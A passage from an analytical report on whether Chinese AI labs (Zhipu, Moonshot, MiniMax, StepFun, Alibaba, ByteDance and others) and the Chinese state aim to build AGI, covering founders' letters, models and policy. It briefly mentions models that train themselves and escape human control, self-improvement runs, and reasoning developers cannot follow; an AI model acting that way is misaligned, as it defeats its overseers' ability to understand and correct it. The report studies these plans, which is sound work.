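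字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, argues that the real bottleneck for agents is organisation, and that adding more agents makes the problem worse. Someone or something has to divide up the goal, hand out permissions and check the results, and agents that check one another may reinforce the same mistake.

字母榜 also describes the promise and limits of self-play, a contest between models in which one sets problems and answers them, and a second finds mistakes and grades the answers. Self-play already produces a lot of useful training material in programming, mathematics and games, where a computer can verify an answer. It is less obvious how it would produce a theory like relativity, because a model can't grade a new theory of physics unless somebody does the experiments.

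Self-evolution is another term for recursive self-improvement, and Tang is unusually open about wanting it. He says AI that trains AI has already taken shape. It may use more computing power than human engineers would, but it saves time, and he thinks speed matters most. He suspects that the clusters of one or two million chips planned abroad are really for this.

Tang also does not expect progress to stop at AGI. He cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, which argues that superintelligence could come from the sheer number of AGI systems, even if no single model ever exceeded human level. If the number the world could run grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100 million after five years, which implies a start of about 1,000. These systems would think much faster than people and copy each other's experience effortlessly, so as a group they would amount to superintelligence. The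 argument resembles Amodei's "country of geniuses" and assumes there would be enough chips and electricity.

### Safety as the fourth line of work

字母榜 interprets safety governance, which does not correspond to any of the three mountains, as a response to the problems that would arise once Zhipu had crossed them. A model that works for weeks keeps acting on its mistakes, a large team of agents can amplify them, and a model that trained itself might reason in ways its developers couldn't follow.

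Tang says this is the part he most wants to stress. He rejects safety "patches" added to a finished model and wants human ethics, social norms and national law written into the model's values as axioms. He also plans to spend resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's decisions from its internal workings. Zhipu's research and development budget for 2025 was only 3.2 billion yuan, so either the commitment is extraordinary or Tang was using a round number loosely.

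TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) translates this part of the plan as "extreme safety governance", while The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* has "ultimate security governance". The Chinese word, 安全, can mean either safety or security. Tang addresses both in the letter, writing about keeping superintelligence aligned with people, but also about serving national strategy and guarding national security.

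His plan for self-training may need some goodwill from the Chinese government. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes China as resisting the kind of AGI in which models train themselves and escape human control. Zhipu's sandbox and national-law axioms would be sensible precautions anyway, but they would also help reassure a government with that view.

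These precautions fit awkwardly with Zhipu's release policy. Tang promises to keep making frontier models as open as possible, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. A user with a model's parameters can try to train out the values Zhipu gave it.

### How much weight the letter can bear

Tang addressed the letter to "every Zhipu person" and to partners who care about the future of AI. It came two days after Zhipu announced a large sale of new shares, and 字母榜 treats it as an explanation of how Zhipu would spend the money.

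Tang says in the letter that Zhipu won't chase short-term income from applications. But according to 字母榜, the company told investors in the share sale that the new money would pay for commercial expansion and acquisitions as well as research and computing power. The two statements don't entirely agree, though they are compatible if research gets most of the money.

Zhipu's conduct is better evidence of its aim. On the day the company listed, Tang announced X-Lab, a division for exploring new model architectures and "cognitive paradigms" in line with Zhipu's long-term AGI roadmap, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026). X-Lab has no particular product to deliver, so sales alone are unlikely to explain it. Zhipu also planned to spend the proceeds of a second listing, in mainland China, on AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms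 scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

Zhipu is also plainly a frontier lab. 36氪 reports that GLM-5.2 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several core measures. According to 字母榜, the software company Databricks had more than 3,000 engineers use GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 for the same work and got similar results, at $1.28 a task for GLM-5.2 and $1.94 for Opus. Zhipu has the means to make a serious attempt to reach the sum of all humanity's intelligence, though being good at programming is still some distance from that.

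### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Chan reports that Yang said he named the company for a "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. Its Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "the dark side of the moon". A name alone is weak evidence, but Yang runs the company and, unlike Amazon's executives, has said what the name stands for, so Moonshot's aim counts as stated. It is less clear what he would accept as having reached AGI.

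Moonshot first focused on long context, the ability of a model to take in a large amount of text at once. Its Kimi chatbot could read about 200,000 Chinese characters when it came out in October 2023, far more than most rivals, and by March 2024 Moonshot was testing a version that could read two million. Yang argued that long context was a foundation for AGI, because a model that could hold everything a person had ever told it would not need retraining to suit that person.

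That is one possible answer to the problem of the new employee, and Tang makes a similar argument about memory. But a model has to find the right detail in an enormous amount of text every time it works, whereas an employee has already absorbed it.

Since 2025 Moonshot has focused on agents. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, an open-weight, trillion-parameter model trained to use tools. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could split a job among up to 100 subordinate agents working in parallel. Tang's society of thousands of agents is the same idea on a larger scale.

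Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as the model behind Grok 4.5. According to Chatham House, in August it ranked third on the Vals Index, which is based largely on professional tasks, behind two Claude models. Anyone could download K3, and it cost much less to run than the leading American models.

A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model available at the start of December. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it trailed the best public closed models by about three months. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they haven't released, so Moonshot is probably further behind the frontier than that. It is still close enough to show that it has the skill to pursue its AGI ambitions.

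### MiniMax

MiniMax tells investors that it is working toward artificial general intelligence. *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the company on its listing, describes it as "committed to advancing the frontiers of artificial intelligence toward artificial general intelligence". In a profile published by Caproasia, a financial news site, MiniMax says the same about itself and calls itself "a leading global Artificial General Intelligence technology company".

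That last phrase can't mean that MiniMax has built AGI because, according to the next sentence of the profile, the company is still working towards it. Neither description specifies what AGI would be able to do. The company's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", is about who should have the technology, like the word "personal" in Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence".

Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, is taking what Chan calls a multimodal route to AGI. The reasoning is that people learn from what they see and hear as well as from words, so a system trained only on text would lack much of what people know. MiniMax has models for language and programming, video (Hailuo), speech and music.

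Liang takes nearly the opposite position on video and has reportedly chosen to stay out of that market. His choice is better evidence of an interest in AGI than MiniMax's decision to enter it, because Chinese customers pay for video generation and MiniMax would have good reason to sell it whether or not it led to AGI.

MiniMax also faces a technical gap, because its products are separate models, each good with one medium, and together they aren't yet a general system. For the multimodal route to lead to AGI, learning from video would have to improve a model's reasoning about other things. MiniMax may well be working on that, but a popular video generator isn't evidence that it has succeeded.

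On 10 July 2026, the day before Tang's letter, Yan promised in a letter to take no pay until MiniMax achieves AGI. He also promised to give the team shares worth 4% of the company over four years and to put another 1% towards supporting open-source developers, according to 可杨 (2026) in *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布*.

A founder with a large shareholding can easily give up a salary. The shares are a bigger sacrifice, because 5% of MiniMax was worth about HK$4.2 billion (roughly $540 million) at that week's market value. But Yan had another reason to make a gesture, as early investors had just become free to sell and the share price had fallen by almost 18% in a day. 字母榜 found his letter less specific but more forceful than Tang's.

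The promise about pay also depends on someone deciding when AGI has arrived, and a loose enough definition would let Yan resume drawing a salary at any time. Still, the promise commits him personally to the goal, which a lawyer's description of the company does not. Together, the promise and the description are enough to count AGI as a stated aim.

### StepFun

Jiang Daxin left a senior research post at Microsoft to found StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. He has the most orderly plan of the four founders, with three stages on the way to AGI that he explained in 2024:

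1. **Simulating the world.** A model learns to imitate what is in its training data, as ordinary language models do when they predict the next word.
2. **Exploring the world.** The model tries things out and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. Jiang thought OpenAI's o1 had opened this stage.
3. **Inducing the laws of the world.** The model discovers regularities that people haven't found and helps scientists to make discoveries.

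The last stage resembles Tang's relativity standard and the fifth level of Zhipu's scale. StepFun also has a development plan that starts with models for a single medium, such as text, and moves to multimodal ones. It would then combine understanding and generation in one model, so that the same system can interpret and draw pictures. That would lead to a world model and eventually to AGI.

Combining the two abilities addresses the gap in MiniMax's approach. A model that can generate the next few seconds of a scene must have learned something about how objects behave, and it might be able to use that knowledge if it also does the reasoning. LeCun would object that generating whole scenes wastes effort on unpredictable detail.

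StepFun was still training its own large models in early 2026. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January, and in February it released Step 3.5 Flash, an open-weight model with about 196 billion parameters. StepFun designed the model to be fast and cheap, and it is much smaller than Kimi K3. The company's aim is as clear as Moonshot's, but the case for calling it a frontier lab is weaker, and depends more on its money and staff than on having one of the best models.

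### The tigers that stopped

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in 2023 with the stated mission of making AGI accessible and beneficial to people. In January 2025 he told the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company would stop training the largest models, because only big technology companies could afford to. Much of the team that trained them moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. By March, 01.AI was selling businesses a platform built around DeepSeek's models.

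Baichuan instead narrowed its goal to medicine. In 2025 its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier built the search engine Sogou, cut back its other businesses. That August it released Baichuan-M2, a medical model adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it was no longer training the base model for its main product from scratch.

Wang had reconciled this with his original ambition by arguing that making an AI doctor was itself a test of AGI, since a good doctor needs knowledge, reasoning, memory and the ability to talk to people. The argument has some merit, but a company could pass the test with a system that was excellent at medicine and mediocre at everything else, and aiming for general ability within one field isn't equivalent to aiming for AGI. The narrower definition also suits a company that can't afford to pursue a broader one.

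Both companies stopped pursuing AGI without having to decide it was a bad idea. Lee's reason was cost, which became harder to justify once DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open-weight models, because a start-up could download a better base model than it could train. Both companies come off the list because they are no longer frontier labs, even if their founders still hope to build AGI. A founder's statements are reasonable evidence of a company's aims, but poor evidence that it will still be pursuing them after two hard years.

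Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun kept training partly because they could still raise money. 可杨 reports that investors in the two listed companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, are now paying more attention to how they will deliver on their long-term promises. Zhipu's 2025 loss was more than six times its revenue. Tang can treat profit as incidental as long as people keep buying Zhipu's shares, but MiniMax's shareholders have already been quick to sell theirs.

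## Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and other large Chinese companies

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has named AGI as the first goal of the company's AI strategy and expects superintelligence to follow. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has a research team devoted to general intelligence. Tencent and Baidu also train large general-purpose models, but neither has said that AGI is its goal.

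Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, and names Wu and DeepSeek's Liang as exceptions. Zhipu and the other start-ups that kept training models are also exceptions. The description fits the large companies better than these start-ups, because most of the large companies ran shops, games or search engines long before they had language models.

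| Company | Wording of the goal | Who and when | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" | Eddie Wu, February 2025 | Stated |
| ByteDance | New approaches to general intelligence | The Seed team's description of itself | Stated, but only by Seed |
| Ant Group | An "AGI initiative" | The model team's page for developers | Stated, but only by the model team |
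| Xiaomi | "the AGI in our minds" | Luo Fuli, November 2025 | Stated, but only by the head of the model team |
| Tencent | None | Nobody | No aim shown |
| Baidu | None | Nobody | No aim shown |
| Meituan | None | Nobody | No aim shown |
| Huawei | None | Nobody | No aim shown |

"No aim shown" means that a company trains general-purpose models but has given too little evidence to infer, even weakly, that it aims to build AGI. It differs from a disclaimed aim, which means that the company has rejected AGI as a goal.

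### Eddie Wu's three stages

Wu stated the goal to analysts on an earnings call on 20 February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. This statement is presumably why Aguirre listed Alibaba. It is good evidence because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Alibaba's own account of the call (2025) repeated that AGI was its "primary objective".

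His reasons were commercial. According to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI*, Wu described AGI as AI that can replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities. He said that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so AGI might influence or even replace that half. This estimate is rough, because 80% of half is 40%, and some of those wages pay for physical work that a language model can't do. Wu evidently sees AGI as a supply of labour, a view also found in OpenAI's charter.

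He explained the goal at length on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. In the transcript published in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he defines AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, and says that its purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. He calls AGI inevitable, but only a beginning. He adds that superintelligence (ASI) would be able to improve itself, and expects AI to reach it in three stages:

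1. **Emergence of intelligence.** Models learn from the text that people have put online, until they can converse and reason. Wu said they were already approaching the best human performance in some disciplines, such as competition mathematics.
2. **Autonomous action.** People set a goal, and AI breaks it into tasks and uses tools to carry them out. Wu placed the industry at this stage. He thinks coding matters most here, because an agent that can write any software it needs could in theory handle a problem of any complexity.
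3. **Self-iteration.** AI learns directly from the world, redesigns itself and overtakes people.

Wu thinks AI needs raw data from the physical world to reach the third stage. His example is a carmaker planning next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. An AI that sees only the surveys has second-hand information, but one that could read all the data from the vehicles might design a far better car than a human team would.

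AI would also have to teach itself, and Wu expects models to build their own training infrastructure, upgrade their own architecture and adjust their parameters after every interaction. This combines recursive self-improvement with continual learning, for which Wu offered no working method.

The three stages in the speech don't include AGI, so it is hard to say when Alibaba would have reached its first goal. Wu called better coding a necessary step on the path to AGI, so he apparently thought AGI was still to come. Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, he listed the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, according to zhangxinyue (2025). If these are the same three stages, AGI is the stage that he had said in the speech the industry was already in.

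ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence, but promoting superintelligence isn't quite the same as aiming to build it. 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, reported that ASI was Alibaba's own ultimate goal (终极目标), and Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) quotes Wu using that phrase. The English transcript contains no such sentence. Wu forecasts where AI will go and says that Alibaba's investment will help to "welcome the era of ASI", which a company that only rented out computers could also say. In 2025 there was therefore much stronger evidence that Alibaba aimed at AGI than that it aimed at superintelligence.

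### How superintelligence sells cloud computing

Wu spent much of the speech on Alibaba's cloud business. He argued that large models will replace today's operating systems, because people will describe what they want in ordinary language and a model will write the software. Alibaba therefore gives away many of its Qwen models (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese), hoping that Qwen will become the "Android" of AI. Wu expects only five or six "super AI clouds" in the world to be large enough to run the models. Alibaba intends to own one, and was already investing 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years.

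He also argues that agents working in factories, hospitals and shops would use cloud computing and supply the raw data AI needs to improve itself. The second stage would therefore bring in revenue and prepare for the third. This theory suits a cloud company's commercial interests, since it treats selling more computing power as a step towards superintelligence.

That gives Wu a reason to hold the theory whether or not it's right. DeepSeek's approach to AGI led it to pass up a market for video models, whereas Wu's approach requires Alibaba to do more or less what it would want to do anyway. So it's harder to judge Wu's sincerity from Alibaba's conduct than Liang's from DeepSeek's.

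### What Alibaba said and reorganised in 2026

On 16 March 2026 Alibaba put its model research, its Qwen assistant and its AI tools for businesses into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, which Wu runs. The group's goal is to create, deliver and apply tokens, according to *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026). Alibaba has organised its research around what it sells, since cloud customers pay for AI by the token.

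Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) attributes the change to Alibaba losing ground to "nimble startups" while demand for AI agents surged. According to The Standard's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI focused business group*, Alibaba had also lost Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen models, in early March. He was the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year.

A week after the reorganisation, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, gave a speech describing agents as "virtual knowledge workers". He said white-collar work accounts for nearly $50 trillion of the $110 trillion world economy, and presented that as the market for agents (Alibaba, 2026). Alibaba's summary of the speech doesn't mention AGI, but software that could do most white-collar work would satisfy much of OpenAI's definition of it.

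In June, Alibaba moved its main model unit again, into a business called Token Foundry. Dou reports that Alibaba also asked Zhou Jingren, newly promoted to chief scientist, to set up an AI Future Research Institute for frontier research. The institute is better evidence of a long-term aim than Token Hub, if Alibaba lets it do research without having to deliver a product.

Back at Apsara in September 2026, Wu estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much. Yicai's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he also expected machines to handle 99.9% of cognitive work, which is the same prediction expressed as a share of the total (1,000 parts in 1,001). The prediction concerns the volume of thinking, not its quality, so a vast number of mediocre agents could fulfil it, though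 Wu also expects millions of AI scientists and experts in every field. Alibaba plans more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 to meet the demand.

The conference also provided the best evidence that Alibaba is trying to build superintelligence itself. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that Wu called recursive self-improvement the specific path to it. Qwen 4 was in training, and Alibaba planned to give later versions, including Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, 5 to 10 trillion parameters so that they could handle longer, more complex tasks and "向ASI迈进" ("advance towards ASI"). This ties the goal to specific planned models, which the 2025 speech did not do.

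Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs, according to a company press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). Over 33 cycles, the model designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, rose from 40 to 45. In a separate experiment lasting more than 60 hours, it reduced the area of a chip component by 42% without losing performance.

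Some of the five points came from other training techniques, and Alibaba did not say how much its engineers could have achieved in the same month. The model also refined an existing version of itself, which is easier than training a successor from scratch. Even so, the run carried out part of what Anthropic calls "closing the loop". Two months earlier, Tang had only promised something similar for Zhipu.

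### ByteDance

ByteDance set up its Seed team in 2023 to build its foundation models, including those behind its popular chatbot, Doubao. Seed says its purpose is to find new approaches to general intelligence and pursue the upper limit of intelligence. It also trains some of China's strongest models, so its interest in general intelligence goes beyond research.

In January 2025 Chinese media reported that Seed had started a long-term AGI research programme called Seed Edge. It had five subjects:

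- the limits of reasoning
- the limits of perception
- designing models and hardware together
- a new way for models to learn
- a new way to make models better by scaling them up

Seed Edge reportedly gave its researchers their own supply of computing power and judged their work over longer periods than is normal at ByteDance, which is known for testing products quickly and dropping the ones that fail. A month later, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead Seed's basic research.

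ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, reportedly told staff in February 2025 that pursuing the upper limit of intelligence was a priority for the year. This does not amount to a stated aim of building AGI, since every developer wants a more intelligent model. That aim is therefore Seed's, not the whole company's, much as Microsoft's stated aim is that of Suleyman's division.

ByteDance is open about its AGI mission but fairly secretive about its progress. Seed has a public website, publishes many papers and has released some open-weight models, but ByteDance keeps its strongest Doubao models closed. The company has no public shareholders, so it doesn't have to defend the goal in a prospectus or annual report. Liang's priorities and the details of Seed Edge became public mainly through press reports, and neither he nor ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has given a public account of AGI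 comparable to Wu's speech. Outsiders know that ByteDance has a long-term AGI programme, but not what would count as success or how much of the company's computing power the programme gets.

### Tencent and Baidu

The 2020 survey defined AGI projects loosely and counted research arms of both companies. Tencent's AI Lab was then known for Juewu, a program that had beaten professional players at the video game *Honor of Kings*. Researchers, including those at DeepMind, often treated games as a testing ground for more general AI. Today, a company that trains language models needs a clearer connection to AGI than game research to count as an AGI project.

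Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, told shareholders in May 2023 that AI was an opportunity on the scale of the discovery of electricity. Wu uses the same comparison, but Ma drew almost the opposite conclusion from it, that producing the light bulb a month earlier would not matter much in the long run and that Tencent shouldn't rush out unfinished work. He was talking about how to compete, and didn't say what Tencent would eventually build.

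Tencent's hiring suggests more ambition. In December 2025 it appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on agents, as chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its large language models. Yao may well want to build AGI, but Tencent has not adopted that goal and might have hired him just to improve its chatbot.

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, has been more openly doubtful. At a conference in Paris in May 2024, he said AGI, which he defined as AI as intelligent as a person, was more than ten years away, while others were saying two to five. He argued that the best models were far from that level and that nobody knew how to reach it. He also complained that AI was improving too slowly.

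Li's forecast is about timing and doesn't rule out AGI as a goal. Someone who thinks AGI is distant can still be working towards it, and Li presumably wants faster progress, since he finds the current pace too slow. His forecast is also dated, because he made it before reasoning models and before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

Li's view of which parts of the AI industry make money is stronger evidence against an AGI aim than the forecast is. In 2024 he urged Chinese companies to compete over applications instead of models. In November 2025 he argued that a healthy AI industry should be an inverted pyramid, in which models are worth more than chips and applications are worth far more than models. Baidu's search engine and robotaxis are applications of this kind. The company still trains its Ernie models, but Li presents them as a means to those applications, so there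 is no good reason to infer that Baidu aims to build AGI.

### Xiaomi, Ant Group, Meituan and Huawei

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, hired Luo Fuli from DeepSeek to lead its MiMo models. When she announced the move in November 2025, she wrote that intelligence would eventually advance from language to the physical world and that her team was racing towards "the AGI in our minds". She was speaking for her team rather than for Xiaomi, whose products would benefit from AI well short of AGI.

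Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, describes its collection of open models as the home of its AGI initiative. In October 2025 it released Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, and its chief technology officer said that AGI should be a public good. The model team states AGI as an aim but says little about it. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant, but Wu's goal is not evidence that Ant shares it.

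Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat-Flash, an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its founder, Wang Xing, had told investors that March that Meituan would use AI to attack, not just to defend. He was talking about Meituan's own markets, and ambitious plans for those markets don't require artificial general intelligence.

Of these companies, Huawei is the furthest from aiming to build AGI. It trains large Pangu models for industries such as mining and weather forecasting. Zhang Ping'an, the head of its cloud business, said in 2023 that Pangu "does not write poetry" but gets things done. That slogan is about customers and doesn't reject AGI outright. Huawei also supplies chips to laboratories that want to build AGI, but this doesn't make AGI its own goal, any more than selling chips makes it Nvidia's.

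### When a company builds models to defend its business

Tencent and Meituan make money because people use their apps to talk, order or pay. An AI agent that can operate a phone threatens that business, because someone who asks an agent to order dinner may never look at the delivery app. ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE have launched a phone with such an agent, and Brookings notes that China's agentic phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat, Tencent's messaging app.

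Tencent could keep other companies' agents out for a while, but owning an agent that people prefer would be a more lasting defence. That agent would have to plan, remember and use tools as well as any rival's. Tencent might therefore train a frontier model, hire from OpenAI and buy as many chips as it could get, even if it didn't care whether anyone builds AGI.

Spending and hiring can't separate such a company from one that is aiming at AGI. Some other choices can:

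| Situation | A company defending its business | A company aiming at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A free open-weight model is as good as its own | Adopts it and cuts back on training | Keeps training |
| Chips are scarce | Serves customers first | Reserves chips for research |
| A research group has nothing to sell | Moves it into a product team | Protects it for years |
| Its models already satisfy customers | Makes them cheaper | Pursues abilities that customers haven't asked for, such as doing AI research |

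In February 2025 Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to its chatbot Yuanbao, but it kept training its own Hunyuan models. That could reflect an ambition to build AGI, or just the wish of any large company not to depend permanently on a competitor. Tencent has done little else that defending WeChat and its games wouldn't explain, so this report gives it no grade. By comparison, Amazon has a department named after AGI, and its grade was only just a weak inference.

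If the reports that Seed Edge has separate chips and longer deadlines are right, ByteDance's actions would be enough to infer that it aims to build AGI, even if Seed had never described its mission. Alibaba's actions alone would be less conclusive. Its self-improvement run and new research institute suggest that it is pursuing AGI, but its March reorganisation looks like an attempt to defend its cloud market, and better models would help it sell more tokens whether or not it wanted AGI. Alibaba is the clearest case among the large companies mainly because Wu has stated the aim so plainly.

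## Whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI

The Chinese state pays for research into general AI, and in March 2026 it put the subject into its five-year plan, but there is little evidence that it is racing to build AGI. Its leaders talk far more about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek aim to build AGI, but we can attribute that aim to the government only if officials' words or conduct show it.

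The claim that the state is pursuing AGI has three premises:

1. China's leaders have named AGI as a goal.
2. They have directed plans and money at it.
3. They have organised state bodies and companies to reach it.

All three are partly true. The first is the hardest to check, because it depends on how one translates a single term.

### What 通用人工智能 means

The term is ambiguous because its first two characters, 通用, can mean "general" or "for general use". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, lists "general artificial intelligence" as a third English version, alongside AGI and general-purpose AI. ChatGPT would have counted as general-purpose AI when it was released.

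Specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree about whether the Chinese term means AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that Pei Wang, an early AGI researcher, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. But CSET's translator of Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* chose "general purpose AI", explaining that Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

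Both could be right about different writers. A researcher who adds "AGI" in brackets clearly means artificial general intelligence, but party officials rarely add it, so their statements have to be interpreted using what else officials published around the same time.

### The Politburo's statement of April 2023

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, first promoted 通用人工智能 in the published summary of a meeting on 28 April 2023. It told officials to attach importance to developing the technology, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Jiang and Feng translated the term as AGI in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*.

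The meeting was about the economy. Irene and Westgarth quote the surrounding passage in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, and it shows that the Politburo had just been discussing electric cars, charging stations and power grids. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the officials may have been thinking only of models like it.

State newspapers then explained the term. The *Economic Daily*, quoted by Heide, defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Chan quotes a *People's Daily* passage that contrasts it with specialised AI, which can do only specific tasks, and concludes that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. The passage doesn't entirely support him, because it also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it generalises as a person does and solves new problems creatively. That describes more than a program with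 several uses, but less than a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

The bureaucracy seems to have taken the Politburo's call for 通用人工智能 to mean something short of human-level intelligence. According to ChinaTalk, which staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic in early 2025, the industry ministry made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Officials aiming for human-level intelligence would presumably have asked for more chips.

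### The five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, encourages innovation in several kinds of AI and then adds "探索通用人工智能发展路径", as quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Xinhua, the state news agency, translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Johanna Costigan prefers the translation "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan published at Stanford University.

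"AGI" is the better translation here. Chinese companies have been selling general-purpose AI since 2023, so the government would have little reason to explore paths towards it. The planners also use a different term for general-purpose models. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close reading of the document by the newsletter AI Safety in China, quotes a separate call to develop "general-purpose large models and industry-specific models" in parallel.

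So the first premise is barely true. China's leaders have named AGI as something to explore, in less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "explore" as a hedge, because Beijing may doubt that scaling up today's models is the only route to general AI. Costigan points out that the government left AGI out of its 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year. The omission suggests that AGI is a distant goal.

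The planners were much more specific about applications. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) includes a box on the "AI+" programme, the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The box lists AI tutors, AI phones, diagnostic tools for local clinics, and robots for jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, but it does not mention general intelligence.

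### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Xi gave a rare public speech on AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Xi compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and says it should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He also asks how people should "get along with thinking machines" and calls for measures to "forestall loss of control".

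Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, believes this was the first time Xi had specifically mentioned losing control of AI. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate had argued that nobody would worry about existential risk from AI without believing that AI could be transformative. But a software agent well short of AGI could do serious damage if it went out of control in a power grid. Arcesati also notes that Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Even if Xi does expect AGI, that does not mean the state is trying to build it.

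### Two readings of the same policies

The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argued in October 2025 that AGI had become a top priority for Beijing. Kyle Chan argues in a Brookings piece that efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products matter more. In his newsletter, he also doubts that Beijing cares about AGI, so the two sources don't independently confirm each other.

| Evidence | Jamestown | Chan |
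|---|---|---|
| National AI plan of 2017 | Made general intelligence a core research target | Mentions it once, in passing |
| "AI+" policy of August 2025 | Made applied AGI a benchmark for modernising the country | Promotes applications and doesn't name AGI |
| Local programmes for 通用人工智能 | Test beds for a national goal | Ordinary support for AI |
| Company leaders who talk about AGI | Companies aligning with the state | An ambition that policymakers don't seem to share |

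Jamestown relies mainly on policy documents and speeches, several of which don't contain the term "AGI". It concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, when he urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones". When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to win the advantage in AI, a few months after DeepSeek released R1, Jamestown took that as "tacit endorsement" of AGI. But in the headline of the official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xinhua told officials to "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". Jamestown also cites a meeting at which the industry ministry discussed "general large models", the kind that Alibaba and DeepSeek already sell.

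Its evidence from local governments is better. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote 通用人工智能. Most of them, such as shared computing power, training data and research on algorithms, would help any company training a language model. But the city also called for "new paths" to general AI through robots and systems modelled on the brain, which suggests it wanted more than chatbots. In April 2025 Shanghai divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Anhui province had already helped to run a national competition that drew more than 300 teams, though it was about applications.

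Brookings relies more on what companies do. Chinese developers build strong models with few chips, give many of the models away, and put AI into cars, phones and robots faster than most American companies. Brookings attributes this partly to "AI+" and other policies, and partly to US export controls, which leave Chinese companies short of chips.

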